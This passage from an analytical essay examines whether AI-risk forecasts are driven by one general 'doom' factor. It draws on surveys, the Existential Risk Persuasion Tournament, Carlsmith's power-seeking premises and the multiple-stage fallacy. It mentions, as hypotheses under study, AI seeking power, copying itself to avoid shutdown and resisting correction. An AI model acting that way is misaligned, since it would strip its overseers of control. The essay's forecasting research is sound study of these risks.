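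Only about 9% of the respondents were safety researchers, which is ten people or fewer, but their answers were so far from everyone else's that they still affect the correlations. Judging by Field's group averages, the gap between safety researchers and the rest would produce a correlation of about 0.15 between statements 5 and 6 even if answers to the two were unrelated within each group. Safety researchers were much less likely than academics to think we can always turn AIs off, but only slightly more likely to expect drives for self-preservation. With so few people, this difference could be chance, though a mood that influenced every answer should have produced more even gaps.

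The exception is statement 2, on moral status, which Field says correlates minimally with the other beliefs. This helps to rule out the explanation that some people simply tick "agree" more often than others. It is weaker evidence about a general factor of doom, because it isn't clear which answer is the more pessimistic one. If anything, it counts slightly against the idea of two coherent worldviews, since one might expect people who see AI as an agent to be more open to the possibility that it has welfare.

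Reading could also be a common cause. Among respondents who knew the term "scalable oversight", meaning ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the others. Field suspects that much scepticism comes from not knowing the safety literature. It is equally possible that worried people seek out that literature. Either way, people may pick up a set of answers from the same books and essays.

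A much clearer single factor appears when researchers ask the public about their worries. For the Clearer Thinking study *What concerns people about AI?*, Travis M. had 403 American adults rate their concern about 16 things in October 2025, from low-quality AI content and job losses to superintelligence and the suffering of AIs. All 120 correlations between pairs of concerns were positive, with an average of 0.48, and one factor accounted for about half the variation. These figures happen to nearly match the one-factor example with loadings of 0.7. But participants rated how concerned they felt. A general factor of doom is supposed to come from such concern affecting people's forecasts, and finding that people who worry about one thing tend to worry about others doesn't show that it does. A higher number also meant more concern on every question, so the correlations could partly reflect some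 people's tendency to choose high numbers.

### The same people and different catastrophes

Forecasters had just answered questions of this kind when Heninger suggested comparing people's doominess across fields. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) with 169 participants. Some were experts on particular dangers, and others were superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate short-range forecasts in past tournaments. Participants made forecasts alone, discussed them within their own group, then argued with the other group, and could revise their numbers along the way.

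The results came out in July 2023. The median expert put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the chance of extinction by then at 6%, where a catastrophe means an event that kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, risk estimates were "highly correlated across topics", so participants who gave higher figures for AI also tended to give higher figures for biological risks and nuclear weapons. The announcement does not give the size of the correlations.

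These dangers are not independent. AI could help someone design a pathogen, and a war between great powers could set off a race to build more powerful AI. In an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), the institute's research director, Ezra Karger, suggested that people may also differ about how fragile the world is, or whether regulators generally respond well, which would affect their estimates for every danger. He saw significant evidence for such differences in worldview after a later project with 22 concerned and sceptical forecasters.

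*The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy 2024) offers a better comparison. Clancy, an economist at the funder Open Philanthropy, asked whether faster science is worth the added danger from engineered pandemics. The answer depended partly on whether to trust the experts or the superforecasters. He estimated that the experts' forecasts implied an annual extinction risk 143 times as high. He looked for signs of bias and found one in a question about natural disasters such as asteroid impacts, supervolcanic eruptions and solar flares. The third of participants most concerned about AI put the chance that such a disaster would kill more than 10% of humanity by 2100 at 0.14%, while the least concerned third put it at 0.01%.

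This is close to the test Heninger proposed. How often large asteroids hit the Earth has nothing to do with how hard it is to align an AI, yet people who were more pessimistic about AI gave a figure for natural disasters 14 times as high. Strictly, someone who expects AI to cause extinction this century should give a slightly lower figure for natural disasters, since AI may already have killed everyone before one happens.

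The answer depends on how well societies cope as well as on astronomy and geology, though. A supervolcano would kill a tenth of humanity only if harvests failed and governments couldn't feed people, so forecasters who believe the world is fragile would give a higher estimate here too. Asking only how likely an eruption of a given size is would avoid this problem.

Another possibility is that people differ in how they handle tiny probabilities. Karger warned that researchers don't know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events. A reader commenting on the institute's announcement cited an experiment in which members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when asked for odds instead of percentages. An employee of the institute thought tournament participants were probably less susceptible to this. But the gap Clancy found is only a factor of 14, so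 even a much weaker effect could matter. Someone who uses 0.1% to mean "very unlikely" will give higher figures for every rare disaster than someone who uses 0.01%, even if they are equally pessimistic.

### Whether the pessimists are the biased ones

Clancy concluded that either the experts are too pessimistic or the superforecasters are too optimistic, and thought the experts were more likely to be wrong. People who are too pessimistic about catastrophes in general may be drawn to studying them, and so become experts. He saw no similar reason why people who are too optimistic about catastrophes should enter forecasting tournaments and do well. Superforecasters also find out when their optimism was wrong, while experts' pessimism may never be tested.

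The selection explanation is plausible. A commenter on the announcement quoted the tournament report as saying that about 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a community in which concern about existential risk is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. But the correlation can't show who is wrong. If the least concerned third were too relaxed about everything, the two figures for natural disasters would be the same as they are now. Deciding who is wrong would require an outside estimate of how often such disasters happen and how many people they kill, and Clancy's argument doesn't use one.

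Feedback is also less helpful here than Clancy suggests. Suppose one forecaster gives a catastrophe a 1% chance, another gives it 0.01%, and it doesn't happen. If the score is the squared error, the first loses 0.0001 points and the second loses practically nothing. Superforecasters could therefore underestimate rare disasters for a whole career without learning it from their scores.

One of Clancy's two other reasons to side with the superforecasters was that participants who were better at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of risk. Among experts, the fifth who were best at this put extinction by 2100 at 1.1%, and the worst fifth put it at 32%. This may show that the less worried understood the debate better. It could also come from people assuming that others think more or less as they do, since that assumption is more accurate for someone near the middle of the group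 than for someone at 32%.

The remaining reason was experts' past forecasts. In one project, futurists and biosecurity experts estimated the chances of biological attacks by various groups from 2013 to 2022. The midpoints of their estimates add up to 2.75 attacks, and there was apparently one. The experts may have been too pessimistic, but if 2.75 was the right expectation and attacks were independent, there would still be one or none about a quarter of the time. Clancy calls the evidence on track records scant, and gave the superforecasters about a 3 in 4 chance of being right.

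In September 2025, after Clancy had written, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reported on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had known answers by then. Experts and superforecasters had been about equally accurate. The best and worst groups were 0.18 standard deviations apart, which was not statistically significant. Experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress, but superforecasters did so by more. Across three AI benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, compared with 24.6% for experts. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of the gold-level Olympiad performance it achieved in July 2025.

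Faster AI progress is the doomy answer on Heninger's list, so here the more pessimistic group was closer to the truth. On climate technology, experts expected direct air capture to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2024, superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the real figure was 0.01 million. The experts were doomier than the superforecasters about AI but more hopeful about climate technology, which counts against the idea that experts are just gloomier people. However, these were partly different experts, and a simpler explanation may be that specialists expect the technology they study to advance quickly.

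The institute also compared each participant's accuracy with their estimates of long-run risk and found correlations close to zero. The people most worried about 2100 forecast the next three years about as accurately as everyone else. This removes one possible reason to dismiss them, but it doesn't show that they are right. Individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that predicted no change, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen. A record on such questions is weak evidence of how well anyone can judge the risk of an unprecedented catastrophe.

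### Agreement about the near future

One result from the tournament also counts against a general factor, at least in its simplest form. The participants most and least concerned about AI had "surprisingly high levels of agreement" on 45 shorter-run indicators, according to a passage of the tournament report quoted by another commenter. If one mood determined every answer, the two groups should have disagreed about the next few years as well.

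A forecaster's mood could still affect forecasts where there is little evidence. Short-range forecasts can follow a visible trend, and someone will soon check them. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that people strongly concerned about AI made particularly extreme long-range forecasts, but not short-range ones. They also found that four months of discussion barely changed either side's views, and suggest that people looked for evidence to confirm their views when feedback was less likely to embarrass them.

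That is a reasonable explanation, but a detailed model of AI could produce the same pattern. Someone who expects a fast takeoff thinks the world will look fairly normal until shortly before it changes completely, so they should give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. The long-range AI forecasts therefore can't distinguish general pessimism from a detailed model of AI. The natural-disaster question is a better test, because a belief about takeoff is no reason to expect more asteroids, and worried and unworried forecasters still differ on that question.

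## Estimating the questions separately and combining them

Heninger recommends answering specific questions "independently" in the everyday sense of thinking about each one on its own merits, so that gloom about timelines doesn't affect an answer about governance. In statistics, two events are independent if learning that one has happened doesn't change the probability of the other. Someone could follow Heninger's advice carefully and still get a badly wrong p(doom) by assuming that the events themselves are statistically independent.

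Suppose a catastrophe requires three things: developers fail to align a powerful AI, regulators let them release it, and nobody manages to shut it down. If each has a 50% chance and they are statistically independent, the chance of all three is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%.

Now suppose all three depend on how competent institutions are. There is a 50% chance that institutions are bad, in which case each failure has an 80% chance, and a 50% chance that they are good, in which case each has a 20% chance. The average for each failure is still 50%, but the chance of all three is now

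0.5 × 0.8³ + 0.5 × 0.2³ = 26%

which is more than twice as high. A forecaster can get this right without modelling institutions explicitly, by asking how likely each failure is *given that the earlier ones have happened*. Each failure is evidence that institutions are bad, so the later probabilities go up:

| Step | Chance that institutions are bad, given the earlier failures | Chance of this failure |
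|---|---|---|
| Developers fail to align the AI | 50% | 50% |
| Regulators let them release it | 80% | 68% |
| Nobody shuts it down | 94% | 76% |

Multiplying the last column gives 26% again. Common causes don't always raise the total risk, though. If any one of the three failures were enough for a catastrophe, the risk would be 87.5% with independent failures but 74% with the common cause, because the failures would tend to happen together, making it more likely that none happened.

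The calculation should include real connections between events. Heninger objects to the "spurious correlations" that a general factor of doom adds.

### Six premises about power-seeking AI

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated conditional probabilities for six premises in a report on whether AI systems that seek power could cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later asked superforecasters to estimate the same probabilities. Carlsmith published the results in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023).

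| Premise, assuming all the earlier ones | Carlsmith | Superforecasters (median) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI that plans and understands its situation | 65% | 80% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% |
| 3. Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 58% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
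| 5. This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six multiplied | 5% | 0.2% |
| Overall estimate | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters were less worried than Carlsmith overall but gave higher probabilities for the first three premises. The probabilities for those three multiply to 42% for the superforecasters and 21% for Carlsmith, while those for the last three multiply to 0.5% and 25%. A single level of doom can't explain why the superforecasters were higher on the first three and lower on the last three. The breakdown also shows that part of the disagreement is about ethics rather than AI, since Carlsmith considers the sixth premise largely a matter of ethics and was less inclined to defer to forecasters on it.

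The superforecasters' overall estimate was five times the product of their medians on the separate questions. Multiplying may push estimates down, but the product of medians can differ from the median of each person's product, so some of the gap may come from combining different people's answers. In the first round, when the forecasters worked alone, the median overall estimate was 0.3%, lower than the product of the medians, which was about 0.9%.

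Good Judgment's survey also asked forecasters whether multiplying gave them a significantly different figure from estimating the risk directly, and in which direction. In the first round, 13 of the 21 forecasters gave an overall figure that matches the product of their six answers, which suggests that most were content with the product or simply reported it. The largest departures were upward. One forecaster's answers multiply to about 0.4%, but their overall estimate was 15%. Another's multiply to 0.007%, but their overall estimate was 5%. These two people either disbelieved some of their own conditional answers or were thinking of catastrophes that the six premises leave out.

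A differently worded question also produced a higher figure. The superforecasters gave a 40% chance of AGI by 2070 and, if it arrived by then, a 6% chance that loss of control would cause extinction or drastically curtail humanity's potential by 2200. Multiplying the two gives 2.4%. The later deadline could explain why this is higher than 1%, so the two answers may be consistent.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

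Yudkowsky had already warned against this kind of calculation in *The multiple stage fallacy* (2016). His main example was a forecast from August 2015, in which the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him at best a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets put it at 75%.

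Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* breaks the error into parts. People forget to make the later probabilities conditional on the earlier steps, or don't adjust them enough, because imagining a surprise changes their view less than living through it would. They overlook other routes to the outcome. They also avoid extreme probabilities, which causes a larger error as the number of steps grows. If ten steps each have a true probability of 95%, the chance of all ten is 60%, but someone who cautiously says 80% for each will get 11%.

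Multiplying the probabilities is correct when they are conditional and the list covers every route, so Yudkowsky went too far in concluding that people should not reason this way at all. He had criticized Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work. Kaufman replied that all the figures were already conditional.

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog gave the same reply about a more recent estimate, a 2.6% chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone. He gave a 10% chance that nobody builds superintelligent agents, 70% that ordinary training aligns them, 70% that better methods work if ordinary training fails, 60% that people see the danger and shut the AI down if those methods fail too, and 20% that the AI couldn't defeat humanity anyway. The chance that none of these happens is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 ≈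 2.6%.

Max Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, answered that calling the steps conditional doesn't make them so. At the third step, for example, if ordinary training has failed, alignment is probably harder than Bentham's Bulldog now thinks, which should lower his confidence in the better methods too. Lowering that figure from 70% to 40% would double the total risk. Harms also pointed to routes outside the list, including people deliberately misusing AI. Bentham's Bulldog separately gave misuse 8%, which is three times the risk from the whole five-step chain.

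Long lists can also make catastrophe look too likely. In Harms's example, someone gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each of the next hundred years, because 99% sounds reasonable for a distant year. Together, these estimates imply a 63% chance of doom. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes a similar danger in adding up many separate ways for something to happen.

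The estimate can therefore depend largely on whether a forecaster lists things that must go wrong or things that must go right. In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, the forecaster Eli Lifland objected that Carlsmith asks how to avoid catastrophe rather than how to reach a state where catastrophe is extremely unlikely, and thought this framing might bias estimates downward. Six events with a 50% chance each give a 1.6% risk if all six must go wrong for catastrophe to happen, but a 98.4% risk if all six must go right to avoid it. A forecaster who is unsure which list to use could try both and check whether the chances of catastrophe and survival add up to 100%. If they don't, the format is affecting some of the answers.

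### When the total was there first

In June 2025 the blogger Liam Robins tried to work out a p(doom) from a list of eleven claims, each of which would undercut the case for doom if true. Robins gave a 15% chance that AGI won't arrive by 2040, for instance, and a 20% chance that aligning superintelligence is tractable. Combining the estimates in a flowchart gave a 31% chance of doom.

Robins then reduced this for three general reasons, multiplying it by 0.75 because past predictions of doom had failed, by 0.2 because superforecasters were sceptical, and by 0.6 because AI developers and governments didn't act as if they were worried. The final figure was 2.76% by 2040.

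One reader objected that the last three numbers largely determined the result. They multiply to 0.09, so the total could not exceed 9% whatever the eleven answers were. The reader also suspected that Robins might have chosen different adjustments if the first stage had come out differently. Robins had believed before starting that the risk was between 1% and 5%, and acknowledged that ending up in the middle of that range was a reason for suspicion. This is close to what Heninger worries about, because the answers to the separate questions implied a much higher risk, and three broad judgments then brought the estimate back into the range Robins had started with.

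The 9% ceiling comes partly from an arithmetic mistake. Robins called the adjustments Bayes factors, which should multiply the odds, not the probability. A 31% chance is odds of about 0.44 to 1, and multiplying by 0.09 gives 0.04 to 1, or 3.8%. The correction is small here, but using odds removes the ceiling, so a first-stage estimate of 99% would come out at about 90%.

The adjustment for superforecasters is also shaky, because Robins based it on a group that researchers had recruited for being sceptical.

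### Whether specific cruxes explain the disagreement

That group took part in what Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, call an adversarial collaboration. In April and May 2023, the project brought together 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. Over eight weeks of reading, forecasting and arguing, the median sceptic spent 80 hours and the median concerned participant spent 31. The participants looked for cruxes that would resolve by 2030 and change their estimates of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100.

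The concerned group's median went from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' from 0.10% to 0.12%. Both groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the gap. No near-term question explains much of it either. Resolving one of the best cruxes would be expected to close about 1 percentage point of a gap of more than 20. One of the strongest cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down.

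The groups also wanted different evidence, so settling one group's main uncertainty would often not change the other's mind. The most informative questions for the concerned participants tended to be about alignment research, while the sceptics cared more about lethal technologies and real demonstrations of AI seeking power.

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tried to find better questions. They asked 21 experts and three superforecasters to name events that would substantially change their estimates of AI causing extinction by 2100, then asked what would change them further if that event happened. The researchers turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was and what they would believe if it did or didn't happen. An event scores highly only if it is reasonably likely and would change the forecaster's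 mind.

Among questions resolving in 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from forecasting platforms. But even the best new question, about AI causing large-scale deaths followed by an ineffectual response, was only about 6% as informative as learning for certain whether AI would cause extinction. The best platform question was 0.3% as informative. These figures are rough because they come from only eight forecasters making hard judgments about tiny probabilities.

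This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to settle the argument one question at a time, but specific questions could still matter. The two groups' estimates in the collaboration differ by a factor of about 170. Five separate disagreements could produce that gap if the concerned group's probability was 2.8 times the sceptics' on each, since 2.8⁵ is about 170. If the concerned group adopted the sceptics' answer to one of those questions, its estimate would fall from 20% to about 7%.

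However, the important questions may not resolve by 2030. Both groups gave powerful AI about a 90% chance of arriving by 2100, but according to Rosenberg and colleagues, they disagreed about how soon AI will far surpass humans, how often it will develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society will respond. The median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics. Their forecasts were much closer for a broader set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, to which the concerned group gave a 40% chance and the sceptics 30%.

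A few deeper beliefs could still be common causes of several of these answers. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the many species that died out after humans arrived. Neither belief is simply a mood. The researchers didn't measure how the cruxes correlate, so nobody can add up their effects or tell how much a common cause explains. One of the most informative cruxes for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds, which suggests that some of the agreement within each group is social.

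### Building mixed futures

Even if separate estimates don't end the disagreement, they show what a p(doom) leaves out. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, divide the risk into four conditional steps: transformative AI arrives (p₁), it takes over (p₂), it is misaligned (p₃), or it is aligned at first but can't be corrected when something later goes wrong (p₄). The total is

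p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

If all four probabilities are 50%, the total is 19%. If transformative AI is certain to arrive, with a 30% chance of takeover, a 30% chance of misalignment and a 50% chance of being uncorrectable, the total is 20%. The economists give both examples, but the two describe very different expectations. In the first, transformative AI has an even chance of not arriving within the chosen period, while in the second it definitely arrives but people will probably stay in control.

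Heninger suggests writing a story around randomly chosen answers, which is a way to practise imagining mixtures of doomy and non-doomy answers. Of the 512 combinations, 420 have between three and six doomy answers, and only 20 have at least eight answers on the same side.

One mixed combination has short timelines, a gradual takeoff, values that are fragile but teachable, poor corrigibility, simple failures before catastrophic ones, likely extinction without a solution, and governance that is easy to design but hard to enforce. In one possible version, developers build AGI within a few years, but it improves slowly enough for people to study it. Early systems cause embarrassing accidents, and researchers learn to teach an AI a detailed set of values. Because small errors in those values matter and the systems resist correction, developers have to get the details right before deployment. Governments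 quickly agree on a sensible testing regime, but some companies evade it. The outcome depends on whether careful developers stay ahead of the evaders long enough to help contain them.

Five of the nine answers are doomy, and the story has no contradictions. It could end well or badly, so it doesn't settle p(doom). The exercise can therefore show that a mixed future is possible, but not how likely it is. A vivid story can also mislead, because each added detail makes it less probable but often more convincing.

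Estimating the questions separately also helps when new evidence arrives. Suppose an evaluator finds that AI has doubled the speed of research at a leading AI company. That would be a reason to expect a faster takeoff, and perhaps shorter timelines, but it would have almost no bearing on whether two similar ethical systems are similarly good. Someone who became more pessimistic about the ethical question after hearing the news would probably be letting one answer affect another.
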